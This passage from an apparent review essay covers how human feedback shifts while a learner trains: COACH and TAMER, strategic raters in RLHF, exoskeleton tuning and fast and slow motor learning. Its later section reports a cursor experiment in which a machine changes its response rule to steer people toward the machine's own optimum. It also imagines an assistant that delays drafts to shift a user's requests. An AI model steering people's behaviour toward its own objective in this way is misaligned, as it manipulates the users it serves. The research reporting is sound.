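She always wants a short draft with all the details, but she praises the long draft in January and criticizes it in June. Her praise for the ideal draft also shrinks as it becomes routine, and would reach zero if the assistant never wrote anything else. Animal trainers learn to taper rewards in this way. MacGlashan and colleagues show that when someone scores the middle of three actions by its advantage, the score reverses in the same way as the learner moves from the worst action to the best.

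In each month, the long draft scores exactly 3 points more than the draft with missing details. V is the same for every draft of a given summary, so it cancels when she compares two of them. In longer tasks the cancellation is less complete, because Q also depends on what the learner will do next.

The advantage only roughly fits the results of the dog experiment. A dog that always takes the detour has an advantage of zero for doing so again, yet people gave it −18.3. A dog that had previously taken the shortest path should have received the harshest scores, but it didn't. People seem to have judged both the detour itself and how it compared with the dog's past behaviour.

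*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers people who compare two clips by how far each falls short of the best possible behaviour. An advantage measured this way does not change as the learner improves, so it would not produce the press officer's reversal.

### The COACH update

MacGlashan and colleagues built a learning method, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), for feedback that works like an advantage. In its simplest form, one update has four steps:

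1. The learner takes an action a in situation s, which its policy chooses with probability π(a|s).
2. The person gives feedback f, which may be positive, negative or zero.
3. COACH computes the direction in which to change the policy's parameters θ to make that action more likely. In symbols, this is ∇ log π(a|s).
4. It moves the parameters in that direction by an amount proportional to the feedback, so θ becomes θ + α f ∇ log π(a|s), where α sets the step size.

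Suppose a single parameter, the log-odds of writing a long draft, controls that choice, and the current probability is 10%. With α = 0.5, a score of +2.7 raises the probability to about 27%, and a score of −2.7 lowers it to about 3%. COACH doesn't store a rating of long drafts, so the criticism in June doesn't contradict a rating from January.

Standard policy-gradient methods use the same formula with an estimated advantage in place of the feedback f, as Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) explain in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. If a person's feedback equals the advantage on average, the updates improve the policy on average until no small change would help. To give exactly this feedback, the person would have to know the learner's policy, but in practice they can only estimate it by watching the learner.

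COACH needs two additions for live training. Because people take roughly 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react, it applies each signal to what the learner was doing a moment earlier. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a running sum of the directions from step 3 that gives progressively less weight to older actions, so that one signal can reinforce a whole sequence of actions.

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER in a simulated grid, using the exact advantage as feedback. COACH learned best, while 29% of TAMER's runs never improved in 100 attempts at the task. This may overstate the gap, because the simplified TAMER in this test added up the feedback for each action instead of learning to predict it. When the feedback was a fixed judgment of each action, TAMER did slightly better than COACH.

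In their robot demonstration, one of the researchers used TAMER to teach a wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving many rewards in quick succession, and to move forward when it saw a cylinder. Shown both objects, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer then gave it a single reward, and it moved forward. The reward was smaller than TAMER's estimate of the value of staying still, so it lowered that estimate below the one for moving. Under COACH, any positive reward makes the rewarded action more likely.

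### When the trainer uses another kind of feedback

COACH can fail if people don't give feedback in the form it expects. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, analysed it under three schemes, in which the trainer gives the immediate reward for each step, marks each action 1 or 0 for whether it matches the intended policy, or gives the advantage.

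The problem arises because COACH's update leaves out the discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that reduces the value of a reward for each step of delay. In an example from Shah and colleagues, going left gives a reward of 4 at first and 14 in total, while going right gives 10 at once. If the remaining 10 on the left arrives one step later, going left is worth 4 + 10γ, which exceeds 10 only when γ is above 0.6. At γ = 0.5, going left is worth 9, so the learner should go right. According to their analysis, COACH behaves as if γ were 1, so it compares 14 with 10 and goes left.

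Shah and colleagues' fix, episodic COACH, counts the steps t since the start of each attempt and multiplies each update by γ to the power t. It also keeps earlier actions in the trace without decay. In the example, the delayed 10 now counts as 5, which gives the correct total of 9. They prove that this version converges under all three schemes, although in general the policy it reaches is only guaranteed to be locally best.

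They accept that the original COACH should converge under advantage feedback, so the failure is limited to the other two schemes. Their case is less convincing for the 1-or-0 marks, because their own proof shows that always matching the trainer's intended action earns the most at any discount below 1. The proofs also assume that the trainer applies one scheme consistently, so they don't cover someone who begins by rewarding improvement and later marks actions right or wrong.

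### Comparisons within five seconds

Another way to handle changing scores is to compare only those given close together in time. In *Pref-GUIDE*, Ji and Chen (2025) tried this on feedback from 50 people watching a learner play three video games: bowling, a treasure hunt and hide-and-seek. The feedback came from *GUIDE* (2024), whose participants had no training in the games or the algorithms and were told only to assess the learner's performance. They scored it continuously from −1 to 1 for five or ten minutes.

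Ji and Chen suspected that people reward exploration at first and later expect results. To check, they used an image model to represent each short clip as a list of numbers, then plotted the clips so that similar ones were close together. Neighbouring clips often had very different scores, though this was less clear in bowling. They also showed pairs of clips from one person that looked alike and were at least 100 time steps apart, but had very different scores.

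This is good evidence that people scored inconsistently but weak evidence that their criteria shifted. The plots don't mark when each clip occurred, so careless scoring could produce the same pattern. The lookalike pairs were all far apart in time, with no nearby pairs for comparison. Two clips can also look alike when the learner is entering a room for the first time in one and the fifth time in the other, and a person with a fixed standard could reasonably score those differently. A stronger test would match clips of exploration from early and late in training and check whether most of the 50 people scored the later ones lower.

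Ji and Chen take ten successive clips, covering five seconds, and turn the clips' scores into 45 comparisons. If two scores differ by less than 5% of the scale, the pair counts as a tie. They fit a Bradley–Terry reward model to these comparisons and use it to continue training after the person has left. With feedback from the 15 people who had done best on cognitive tests, this model worked better in all three games than one fitted directly to the scores. With feedback from all 50 people, it did slightly worse than the score-based model in the treasure hunt. Deciding each pair by a vote among all 50 people's reward models worked best overall.

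Performance fell when Ji and Chen removed the five-second window, which supports their hypothesis better than the plots do. Purely random errors would spoil nearby comparisons as much as distant ones. But a gradual shift in how someone used the scale would make nearby scores more comparable, and so would feedback relative to the learner's current performance, the latter because V changes little in five seconds. The window also excludes any direct comparison between early wandering and later success.

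### Answers meant to steer

A rater can also choose a response partly for its effect on what the system does next. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) call users strategic if they try to influence later recommendations this way. They built a music player and analysed the behaviour of 657 people over two five-minute sessions. The songs were random, so nobody's clicks changed what they heard.

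The researchers told half the participants that they would receive personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what people in general like. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information.

Participants who were told about likes and dislikes rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those told about listening time. Following instructions could explain part of that gap, but it explains less well why the listening-time group rated 3.0 fewer songs than the uninformed group, since their instructions never mentioned the rating buttons. Expecting personal recommendations led participants to give 3.6 more ratings and skip 3.0 more songs within five seconds.

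These figures show that people adjusted how much feedback they gave, but someone who rates twice as many songs may still rate all of them honestly. If people were steering the algorithm, the information about it should also have mattered more to those expecting recommendations. Cen and colleagues were surprised to find no clear sign of that.

The evidence for misleading ratings comes from their survey. One participant gave a song a thumbs-up to get more punk, explaining, "I hated that Blink 182 song, but I love Blink". Others left songs they liked unrated to avoid getting too many similar ones. About 47% of participants described steering the platforms they normally use, but this estimate is rough because it came from asking ChatGPT to classify the answers in ten separate sessions, and the results varied widely.

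When a system combines several people's feedback, one person may exaggerate to outweigh the others. Suppose three colleagues share the press officer's assistant, which writes summaries of the average length they request. They want 100, 120 and 200 words. If the third colleague asks for 380, the average becomes the 200 she wants. If the first colleague then raises his request to 160, she needs to ask for only 320. Her request falls by 60 words even though she still wants 200.

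*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) proves that a single strategic rater can, in the worst case, make the policy from one existing RLHF method almost arbitrarily bad for the group. The rater does this by exaggerating a preference about a feature that nobody cares about.

A method is strategyproof if no rater can gain by misreporting. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method with k raters can be limited to 1/k of the best achievable average satisfaction. Their proof translates the problem into voting. By a classic theorem, the only strategyproof voting rules are those that always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options, and either kind can serve the group badly.

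Their own method gives only approximate protection against misreporting. It estimates each rater's preferences separately and takes the median for each feature, with an allowance for uncertainty. In the example, the median request is 120 words, and the third colleague can't raise it by asking for more. The method requires a policy that can vary each feature independently. The possible gain from misreporting shrinks as each rater supplies more comparisons.

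These are mathematical results with no human raters, so they show what a rater could do but not how often anyone does it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic once they understand how a system combines their answers. Paid annotators may not know how their answers are combined or care about the finished model. Regular users of a personal assistant have more reason to steer it, and when it is updated often, they can soon see whether their steering worked.

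### A change that did not happen

A reward model that treats teaching as preference can show a change of taste that never occurred. If the press officer's developers fitted one model to her January scores and another to her June scores, the reward for the long draft would fall from +2.7 to −2.7. They might conclude that she had turned against long drafts, perhaps because of the assistant, even though the draft's value to her was 5 in both months.

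Pooling the scores would hide the reversal, but the model would then underestimate how much the drafts differ in value to her. With 100 drafts in each month, the average scores would be −0.3 for the short draft with missing details, 0 for the long one and 0.3 for the short one with everything included. The model would rank the drafts correctly but put the difference between each and the next at 0.3 points, although the real difference to her is 3.

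A rater who compares two drafts at the same moment judges both against the same baseline, even if that baseline shifts over time. This doesn't help if she deliberately picks the worse draft to make a point.

Assuming that everyone is teaching is also risky. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, studied robots that infer a goal from a person's actions but may not know whether the person is trying to teach. They proved that taking the actions literally is more robust to being wrong about this, and experiments with human data supported the result. The press officer's developers would make the corresponding mistake if they dismissed a real change of taste as an attempt to teach.

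The developers could ask her for extra scores after telling her, truthfully, that those scores will not train the assistant. If her ordinary scores for the long draft fell between January and June while the extra ones stayed level, teaching would be the more likely explanation. If both fell, her taste might have changed, or she might have become used to better drafts.

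## Learning to walk with an exoskeleton while it is being tuned

People get better at walking in an exoskeleton with practice, even if nobody adjusts the device. When engineers adjust it while the wearer is still learning, either the practice or the new settings could improve the wearer's walking or change their opinion. Measuring the wearer's energy use on one fixed setting throughout can help separate the two effects.

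### Tuning with the wearer in the loop

Computer models can't yet predict accurately how a person will respond to a robotic device, so engineers search for good settings by testing them on the wearer. Slade, Atkeson and colleagues (2024), in *On human-in-the-loop optimization of human–robot interaction*, describe the procedure as a loop:

1. The device applies a setting while the person walks.
2. Engineers measure the result, such as the person's energy use, or ask which setting the person prefers.
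3. An algorithm uses the result to choose new settings.
4. The person tries the new settings, and the loop repeats.

Poggensee and Collins (2021), in *How adaptation, training, and customization contribute to benefits from exoskeleton assistance*, judged exoskeleton settings by how much energy wearers used. The exoskeletons helped the ankles push off the ground, and each setting consisted of four numbers: the peak strength of the push, its timing within the stride, and how long the push took to build up and to fade. Wearers tried each setting for two minutes while an instrument estimated their energy use from their breath. In each 18-minute round, the algorithm picked seven settings at random around its current best guess, ranked them by energy use and moved the guess towards the ones that required less. Wearers also walked with the current guess and with a generic setting that never changed.

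Ramella, Ijspeert and Bouri (2025), in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences*, asked for preferences instead. Eight people walked for 20 seconds with one pattern of assistance, 5 seconds with none and 20 seconds with another, then said which pattern they preferred. After 12 such comparisons, the algorithm estimated each person's favourite using the Bradley–Terry formula, with a utility that was a weighted sum of six features of the pattern. In a later round, people still chose their favourite over altered versions of it, which is good evidence that the preference held for the session. But the model gives each person one set of weights, so it can't represent a preference that changes as the wearer learns.

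### Fast and slow motor learning

Motor adaptation is the way people change their movements to compensate for a disturbance. In a typical experiment, a person reaches for a target while a robot pushes their hand sideways. The first reaches curve, but they straighten as the person gradually learns to push back. If the robot then stops pushing, the hand veers the other way because the person is still compensating for the push. Researchers call this an after-effect.

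Smith, Ghazizadeh and Shadmehr (2006), in *Interacting Adaptive Processes with Different Timescales Underlie Short-Term Motor Learning*, explain such learning with two processes that run at the same time. Let F(n) be the force on attempt n and x(n) the force that the person has learned to counter. The error is

e(n) = F(n) − x(n)

and the two processes add up to the person's response:

x(n) = x_fast(n) + x_slow(n)

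x_fast(n+1) = A_fast × x_fast(n) + B_fast × e(n)

x_slow(n+1) = A_slow × x_slow(n) + B_slow × e(n)

A is the share of earlier learning that survives to the next attempt, and B is the share of the error that the process learns from. *Behaviourally driven closed-loop beta-tACS enhances beta activity and motor behaviour* and other studies that fit the model require the fast process to have the larger B and the smaller A, so it learns and forgets quickly. Smith and colleagues estimated A at 0.59 and B at 0.21 for the fast process, and A at 0.992 and B at 0.02 for the slow one.

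Their experiment tested a surprising prediction of the model. Fourteen people practised against a sideways force, then had 15 attempts against the opposite force. After that, the robot confined the hand to a narrow channel, which kept the error close to zero, and measured how hard each person pushed against the side. Running the equations with the fitted values gives these amounts, where 1 would cancel the original force completely:

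| Stage | Fast | Slow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 120 attempts against the original force | 0.14 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| After 15 attempts against the opposite force | −0.43 | 0.23 | −0.20 |
| After 10 attempts with no error | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| After 90 attempts with no error | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The original learning should therefore seem to vanish and then return by itself, which a model with a single process does not predict. People's sideways force did follow this pattern. It began near zero or slightly reversed, rose over the next 10 to 20 attempts in the direction they had first learned, and then slowly faded.

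Someone can thus appear to have unlearned a response when a fast change is only hiding a slow one. This matters for any test that removes an influence and measures the person again. *A double dissociation between savings and long-term memory in motor learning* (2023) cites an earlier experiment in which about half of the slow learning remained a day later. A wearer's response to an exoskeleton setting may likewise depend on both the last few minutes and practice from previous days.

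### What practice added and what tuning added

Poggensee and Collins recruited 15 people who had never worn an exoskeleton. On the first day, they measured how much energy the generic setting saved compared with wearing the exoskeleton switched off. On each of five training days, people walked for 72 minutes with assistance and then did a series of test walks. Each person walked for about nine hours over the whole study.

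The researchers randomly assigned 15 people to three kinds of training, five to each. One group used the generic setting throughout. In the second, the optimiser continued each day from the previous day's result. In the third, it restarted each day from the same point, so those wearers experienced a wide variety of settings all week. Before training, the generic setting saved an average of 10.0% across all three groups. The table shows the savings at the end.

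| Training | Generic setting | Tuned setting |
|---|---|---|
| Generic setting throughout | 28.2% | None |
| Optimisation continued each day | 30.6% | 39.3% |
| Optimisation restarted each day | 17.5% | 11.6% |

Poggensee and Collins attribute about half of the 39% saving to training and a quarter to customisation. The remaining quarter is the 10% that novices saved almost at once. Training added about 21 points on an unchanged setting, and customisation added about 9. An engineer who tested the generic setting on the first day and the tuned setting on the last would measure a 29-point rise in the saving and could easily credit all of it to the tuning.

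These shares are rough, because the groups were small and the 10% is an average over everyone. The improvement with the generic setting was statistically significant in the group whose optimisation continued, but not in the group that used the generic setting throughout, where some people saved a lot of energy from the start.

The 9 points for customisation come from a fairer comparison, since the same people tried both settings on the same days. But they had spent most of their training on settings near the tuned one, so they may have had more practice with it. The tuned settings also had a stronger and later push, on average, than the generic one, so some of the gain may come from a setting that would have been better for everybody. Having the wearers try one another's tuned settings would show how much of the gain came from fitting the settings to each person.

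How the device behaved during training also affected what people learned. On the same generic setting, the group with continued optimisation ended up saving 13 points more than the group with daily restarts. This gap has the same form as the induced difference defined earlier, but in energy use instead of preference. Poggensee and Collins suggest that people who experienced too many different settings may have adopted one cautious way of walking that worked tolerably well with all of them.

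### Hours of adaptation

To estimate how long people took to learn, Poggensee and Collins fitted an exponential curve to energy use on the generic setting:

energy use after t minutes = a + a₀ × exp(−ωt)

Here a is the level at which energy use settles, a₀ is the starting gap from that level, and ω sets how quickly the gap closes. Across all groups, the curve came within 5% of its final level after 109 minutes of assisted walking. The group that used only the generic setting took 218 minutes, compared with 131 for the group with continued optimisation. Moderate variety seems to have helped people learn faster, although both groups finished with similar energy savings on the generic setting.

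The best setting also changed while people were learning. The timing of the push settled within about two rounds, but its strength was still rising after 20 rounds, or six hours. Extending the fitted curve far beyond the data suggests that the strength would have taken about 32 hours to level off. Poggensee and Collins think a slower kind of adaptation in the wearers was responsible.

The order of the settings may have contributed too. For comfort, the researchers sorted the seven settings in each round by strength. If wearers went from the weakest to the strongest, any improvement in their walking during the round would have made the strong settings look better than they were. Fatigue would have had the opposite effect.

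*The characteristics of human-robot coadaptation* (2018) found even slower learning in data from 11 people in earlier experiments. It compared each person's energy use on similar settings at different points in the optimisation. The time constant, which is how long an exponential curve takes to close 63% of the gap to its final level, averaged 238 two-minute tests, or nearly eight hours of walking. It varied widely between people, with a standard deviation of 207 tests, so a single practice period is unlikely to suit everyone. Some of the apparent learning could also have come from slightly better settings, since the settings compared were not identical.

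### Why newcomers come to want a stronger push

Wearers may care about comfort or stability as well as energy. In a 2022 University of Michigan study, Ingraham, Remy and Rouse let 12 newcomers and 12 people who knew about exoskeletons tune the assistance at their own ankles. The university's *Exoskeletons with personalize-your-own settings* explains that each person had a touch screen showing a blank grid. One axis controlled the strength of the push and the other controlled its timing, but the researchers didn't tell anyone this. Newcomers took an average of one minute and 45 seconds to settle on a point.

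In *User preference-based human-in-the-loop tuning of exoskeleton assistance during walking*, Schäfer, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found that people reliably identified their preferred settings by feel alone. This makes it less likely that the newcomers were choosing at random. The newcomers came to prefer more assistance as they gained experience, and the experienced users preferred much more than the newcomers did.

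Skill could explain the change, if newcomers learned to use a stronger push. Poggensee and Collins's results at Stanford support this, because their optimiser used only energy measurements and also moved towards stronger pushes over several days. Comfort could explain it too. Poggensee and Collins report, without having measured it systematically, that their wearers found the generic setting too strong at first and were more comfortable with it by the end. Their bodies may have become better able to handle the push, or the same push may have felt less strange.

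A change of taste would mean that people wanted more assistance even though it was no more useful or comfortable than before. These results don't require that explanation. The gap between newcomers and experienced users is particularly weak evidence for it, because people who enjoy strong assistance may be more likely to start working with exoskeletons.

Energy measurements could help separate the explanations. Researchers could save each newcomer's first and last preferred settings and test both at the start and end of the study. If the stronger setting saved more energy than the weaker one only at the end, skill would probably explain the new preference. If its advantage had not grown, comfort or taste would be a more plausible explanation.

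The press officer's developers can show her the same two drafts in January and June, but the same exoskeleton setting can feel different over time, because what a wearer feels depends partly on how they walk. In Poggensee and Collins's study, an unchanged pattern of assistance delivered less mechanical power as people practised, because they were moving their ankles differently. *Lower limb biomechanics of fully trained exoskeleton users reveal complex mechanisms* (2024) raises the possibility that people in shorter studies have settled on a gait that is better than small variations on it but worse than a different one they haven't yet discovered. A newcomer may correctly judge that a weak push suits their current gait, and prefer a stronger push after finding a better gait.

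### Personal settings against ordinary practice

Schäfer and colleagues gave 11 newcomers a hip exoskeleton and a thumbstick for adjusting four timings in the pattern of assistance. They took 10.9 minutes on average to find a setting they liked. For some timings, their choices differed by more than a fifth of a stride. Walking with the chosen settings used 16.6% less energy than walking with the exoskeleton switched off.

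That saving does not show that the personal choices mattered. When Schäfer and colleagues moved any one of the chosen timings by 4% or 8% of a stride, energy use did not change significantly. Larger shifts, or changing several timings at once, might have made a difference. They also didn't test a single setting shared by all participants, which might have saved just as much energy. People may still have had good reasons for their choices, such as comfort, that energy use doesn't capture.

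*The impact of gait pattern personalization* (Luciani, Poggensee and colleagues, 2026) compared personal and impersonal walking patterns. An exoskeleton moved ten people's legs through three patterns for two minutes each, in an order that varied from person to person. One pattern was predicted from the person's build, age, gender and walking speed, another was an average of many people's walks, and the third came from a randomly chosen stranger.

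Comfort ratings did not differ significantly between the patterns, and the personalised one had the lowest mean rating, at 3.3 out of 7 compared with 4.1 for the average pattern. Trial order mattered more, and after adjusting for the pattern, people rated their third trial 1.4 points more comfortable than their first, and also more natural. If everyone had tried the personalised pattern last, it would probably have looked like a success. Yet when people ranked the patterns, they rated their certainty at about 8 out of 10.

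Getting used to the device seems to explain the rise better than getting more skilled at using it. The researchers had told people to stay passive, and the forces at their knees did not change significantly from trial to trial, though forces were measured only there. The experiment was a weak test of personalisation, because the personalised patterns were no more accurate overall than the average pattern when Luciani and colleagues checked their predictions against recorded walks.

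*Human-in-the-loop optimisation in robot-assisted gait training* (Christou, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2025), a study in Edinburgh, tested exoskeleton settings that an optimiser had tuned to each wearer. Six first-time wearers tried to follow a target walking pattern on a screen, and the exoskeleton pushed their legs back towards the pattern when they strayed. Over two days, the optimiser tried 70 levels of hip and knee stiffness for a minute each. It scored each level on a combination of the wearer's errors, the device's effort and the stiffness itself.

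At the end of each day, people also walked with an untuned baseline stiffness. From the first day to the second, scores improved significantly with both the baseline and the tuned settings, and the tuned settings did no better than the baseline. The optimiser had appeared to settle on a different combination of stiffnesses for each person, but that was not evidence that the tuning had helped. With six people whose performance varied a lot, the study could easily have missed a small benefit from tuning, but practice clearly had the larger effect.

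Customisation may matter more for other devices and people. In his thesis on devices ranging from footwear to prosthetic feet, Thijs Tankink found that the best settings differed substantially between people and that even small changes could affect how well an individual walked (summarised in UMCG's *Promotion T. Tankink*). Patients' gaits also vary more than those of the healthy young adults in most exoskeleton studies.

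### How practice can look like a better setting

Practice can distort an optimiser's rankings while it is still running. Suppose two settings are equally good, but the wearer saves 12% with the first and, after a little more practice, 14% with the second. The optimiser ranks the second setting higher and moves towards it. If the settings are tested in random order, such errors tend to cancel out over many rounds. They don't cancel out if the engineers then pick the best result from the whole history, because someone who keeps improving will usually get their best scores near the end. Christou and colleagues chose one of their tuned settings this way.

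Christou and colleagues point out a related problem with Bayesian optimisation, another common method, which models how the score depends on the setting. Its standard form assumes that this relationship stays the same. If a wearer is improving, an early test can leave the model with a poor estimate for a setting that would now work well. The algorithm may then avoid that setting and never correct the estimate. Christou and colleagues instead used a method that, like the one at Stanford, draws a new set of settings each round and can return to ones it has already tried.

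The press officer's developers could make the same mistake if they updated her assistant every week while she was learning to give it better instructions. Her ratings would rise, and each update would seem to have worked. Poggensee and Collins could see the effect of practice because they repeated the generic setting at the start of every round, even while the optimiser was finding better settings.

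## What happens when both sides learn at once

An exoskeleton's optimiser learns from the wearer's response, and the wearer learns from the settings the optimiser tries. When two learners respond to each other like this, where they end up can depend on how fast each one learns. A small mathematical model illustrates why, though it doesn't describe any particular experiment.

### Meeting partway

Let x be the rater's position and y the learner's. For the press officer, x is the length of draft she prefers and y is the length her assistant writes. At each step, both move part of the way towards where the other was:

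new x = x + a(y − x)

new y = y + b(x − y)

The rates a and b set how far each one moves. To find where they meet, multiply the first equation by b and the second by a, then add them. The adjustments, ab(y − x) and ab(x − y), cancel, so bx + ay keeps the same value after every step. If x and y both settle at some value z, then (a + b)z must equal the starting value, b x₀ + a y₀. This gives

z = (b x₀ + a y₀) / (a + b)

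Suppose the press officer starts at 0 (100 words) and the assistant at 1 (200 words). With a = 0.1 and b = 0.3, they converge on 0.1/0.4 = 0.25, or 125 words. After ten steps, the gap between them is less than 1% of its original size. The assistant now writes what she wants, but her preference has moved a quarter of the way towards its original drafts, which developers would miss if they checked only whether she was satisfied.

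Her share of the movement is a/(a + b), so it depends on how fast she adapts compared with the assistant. If the developers halved the assistant's rate to 0.15, she would move 40% of the way. If they froze the assistant, she would eventually reach 200 words.

The rates also determine whether the two settle. Each step multiplies the gap, y − x, by 1 − a − b. If a + b is below 1, the gap shrinks steadily. If a + b is between 1 and 2, the gap still shrinks but changes sign at every step, so she wants shorter drafts than the assistant writes at one step and longer ones at the next. With a = 0.6 and b = 0.9, neither would overshoot if the other stood still, but they pass each other at every step when both move. If a + b is above 2, the gap grows at every step. This requires at least one of them to have a rate above 1 and so move past the other's last position.

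The outcome changes if something also pulls the rater back towards her starting point, such as a manager who keeps asking for short summaries. Her equation becomes

new x = x + a(y − x) + c(x₀ − x)

The learner stops moving only when y = x, and the rater then stops only when x = x₀. So if they settle, they settle at her original preference, however weak the pull. With c = 0.05 and the other numbers as before, her preference peaks at about 0.20 after five steps, then falls to 0.13 after 20 and 0.04 after 50. Someone who measured it only at the fifth step could mistake a temporary change for a lasting one.

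RLHF exerts a similar pull on the learner by penalising a policy for straying from its reference. If the assistant also has a pull of 0.05 towards its own starting point, the rater and the assistant never fully agree. She settles at 0.22 and the assistant at 0.33, so she keeps most of the change she would have had with no pull on either side.

### People with a goal of their own

The rater in this model simply drifts towards whatever the learner does. Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden (2023), in *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria*, studied people who were trying to achieve something. They ran three online experiments, each with 20 new participants, who moved a cursor left or right to make a bar on the screen as short as possible. The bar showed a cost that depended on the cursor's position, h, and on a number, m, which the machine chose and participants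 couldn't see. The machine had a different cost:

person's cost = h²/2 + 7m²/30 − hm/3 + 2h/15 − 22m/75 + 12/125

machine's cost = m²/2 + h² − hm

The person would do best with h = 0.1 and m = 0.7, and the machine would do best with both at 0. Neither controls both numbers, so the result depends on how each responds to the other. Game theory, the study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide, describes several kinds of equilibrium, or settled outcome, for this situation.

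| Outcome | What it means | h | m | Person's cost | Machine's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | Neither side can lower its cost by changing only its own number | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Human-led Stackelberg equilibrium | The machine responds to the person, who takes that response into account | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectural variations equilibrium | Each side acts on a belief about how the other responds, and both beliefs are correct | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
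| Machine-led reverse Stackelberg equilibrium | The machine picks a rule for responding that makes its own favourite outcome the person's best choice | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.096 | 0.000 |

In Braun, Ortega and Wolpert's *Nash Equilibria in Multi-Agent Motor Interactions* (2009), pairs of people played movement versions of the prisoner's dilemma and a rope-pulling game, and mostly reached Nash solutions. When one person played both sides, using both hands, they found cooperative solutions instead.

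Chasnov and colleagues began with a machine that repeatedly adjusted its number to reduce its own cost. For this cost, the adjustment is

new m = m + α(h − m)

which is the same rule that the assistant followed in the simple model. Each participant met seven values of α, from 0 to 1, in random order. At 0, the machine never moved, and people settled near the Nash equilibrium. At 1, it copied the cursor at once, and they settled near the human-led Stackelberg equilibrium. People could now move both numbers together, and h = 0.2 is where the bar is shortest when m always equals h. The fastest machine therefore gave the person the most control over the outcome.

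The result at α = 0 is weaker evidence than the shift at higher speeds, because the researchers had fixed the machine at −0.2, its action in the Nash equilibrium, and participants only had to find their own. The shift at higher speeds shows people using the machine's responses without being able to see them.

Next, the researchers had the machine estimate how people responded to it. The machine set its number by the rule m = Lh plus a constant, and the constant differed slightly between the two 20-second trials in each pair. The machine used the change in people's cursor positions to estimate how far they moved when m changed. It then adopted the value of L that would be best for it if that estimate stayed true. After ten rounds, L had shifted significantly from 1 towards 1.35, the value in the consistent conjectural variations equilibrium. The cursor positions and the machine's numbers did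 not change significantly.

This learning helped the people but made the machine do worse on its own objective. The machine's estimates matched the theory's predictions well, but it chose each new rule as if people would keep responding as they had to the old one, when in fact they adapted to the new rule.

### How the machine steered people

In the remaining experiment, the machine again played pairs of trials, but this time its rules for the two trials differed slightly in L. It compared its cost in the two trials and moved L in the direction that lowered that cost. The researchers had also given it the location of its best outcome, so every rule it tried passed through that point.

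The person's cost formula shows how changing L can steer someone. If m = Lh, the only part of the cost that can make it worthwhile to leave h = 0 is

(2/15 − 22L/75) × h

At L = 1, the bracket is −0.16, so moving right shortens the bar until h = 0.2, where other parts of the cost start to outweigh the gain. At L = 5/11, the bracket is zero and any move away from the centre makes the bar taller, so the person's best choice is h = 0. That makes m zero too and gives the machine its ideal outcome.

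As the theory predicted, people's positions shifted significantly over ten rounds from the human-led equilibrium towards the machine's optimum. The machine's final costs did not differ significantly from the lowest possible, although its rule had not fully reached the predicted value of L. The machine achieved this without estimating what people were trying to minimise.

The experimenters never changed the person's cost formula or the instruction to keep the bar short, so participants' behaviour shifted while their goal stayed the same. Someone who saw only the cursor might conclude that people had come to like the centre of the screen. If the machine had gone back to copying them, they would probably have returned to 0.2, but the experiment did not test this.

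The press officer's assistant could produce a similar change. Suppose it took longer to deliver a draft the further the length she requested was from 150 words. She might start asking for 150 words to avoid the wait, even though she still liked 100-word drafts best.

The cursor result calls for caution because each person controlled only one number for 10 to 14 minutes, pursuing a goal that the researchers supplied and displayed continuously. Chasnov and colleagues ran variants with other cost formulas, starting rules and machine optima, so the result doesn't depend on a single set of numbers. But they deliberately fixed each person's goal, so the experiment can't show how often machines change people's goals.

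In *Model predictive game control for personalized and targeted interactive assistance* (2026), a robot that assisted people's movements estimated what each person was trying to minimise and updated that estimate as they worked together. Twenty people alternated between trials with and without the robot's help. For one representative participant, the estimates rose from their starting value and levelled off in about 20 seconds. The participant may have changed how they weighed error against effort, or the algorithm may have been correcting a poor first guess about someone who hadn't changed.

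### Controlling a cursor with muscle signals

In *Modeling and Shaping Human-Machine Interactions in Closed-loop, Co-adaptive Neural Interfaces*, Madduri (2024) tested two-sided learning on a harder task. Fourteen people tensed their forearm muscles to make a cursor follow a moving target, while 64 electrodes recorded the muscle activity. A decoder, here a grid of 128 numbers, turned the 64 signals into the cursor's horizontal and vertical speed. The user's side of the loop is the encoder, the way a person turns what they see on the screen into muscle activity.

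Nobody rated anything in this study. The decoder learned by assuming that people were trying to reach the target. Every trial began with a random decoder, so at first the cursor barely obeyed. Roughly every 18 seconds, the system did the following:

1. It took the last 20 seconds of muscle signals, cursor positions and target positions.
2. It calculated the decoder that would have done best on them, counting both the tracking error and a penalty on the size of the decoder's numbers.
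3. It moved the current decoder part of the way towards that one.

The slow version moved a quarter of the way at each update and the fast version three-quarters. Madduri also compared a light penalty with one ten times heavier, and two kinds of random starting decoder. Each person completed all eight combinations twice, in five-minute trials.

| What varied | Effect on tracking | Effect on users |
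|---|---|---|
| Decoder's speed | Error fell more with the slow decoder | Encoders changed less with the fast decoder |
| Penalty | No significant effect | The heavier penalty made people put in more effort, and the cursor moved more slowly |
| Starting decoder | No significant effect | A slight effect on the final pairing of encoder and decoder |

People were adapting too. In all 14 participants, the relation between muscle activity and movement direction changed significantly between the first and last 30 seconds of a trial. Practice carried over between trials, as it did with exoskeletons, and errors from the middle of a trial onwards were lower in the second half of the session.

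### Two ways to reach the same target

To explain the penalty's effect, Madduri starts with a version of the task that has one muscle signal and one direction. If the target is at 1, the encoder E produces a signal of strength E, and the decoder D turns it into a cursor position of D × E. Without penalties, any pair whose product is 1 is perfect, so strong muscle activity with an insensitive decoder works as well as weak activity with a sensitive one.

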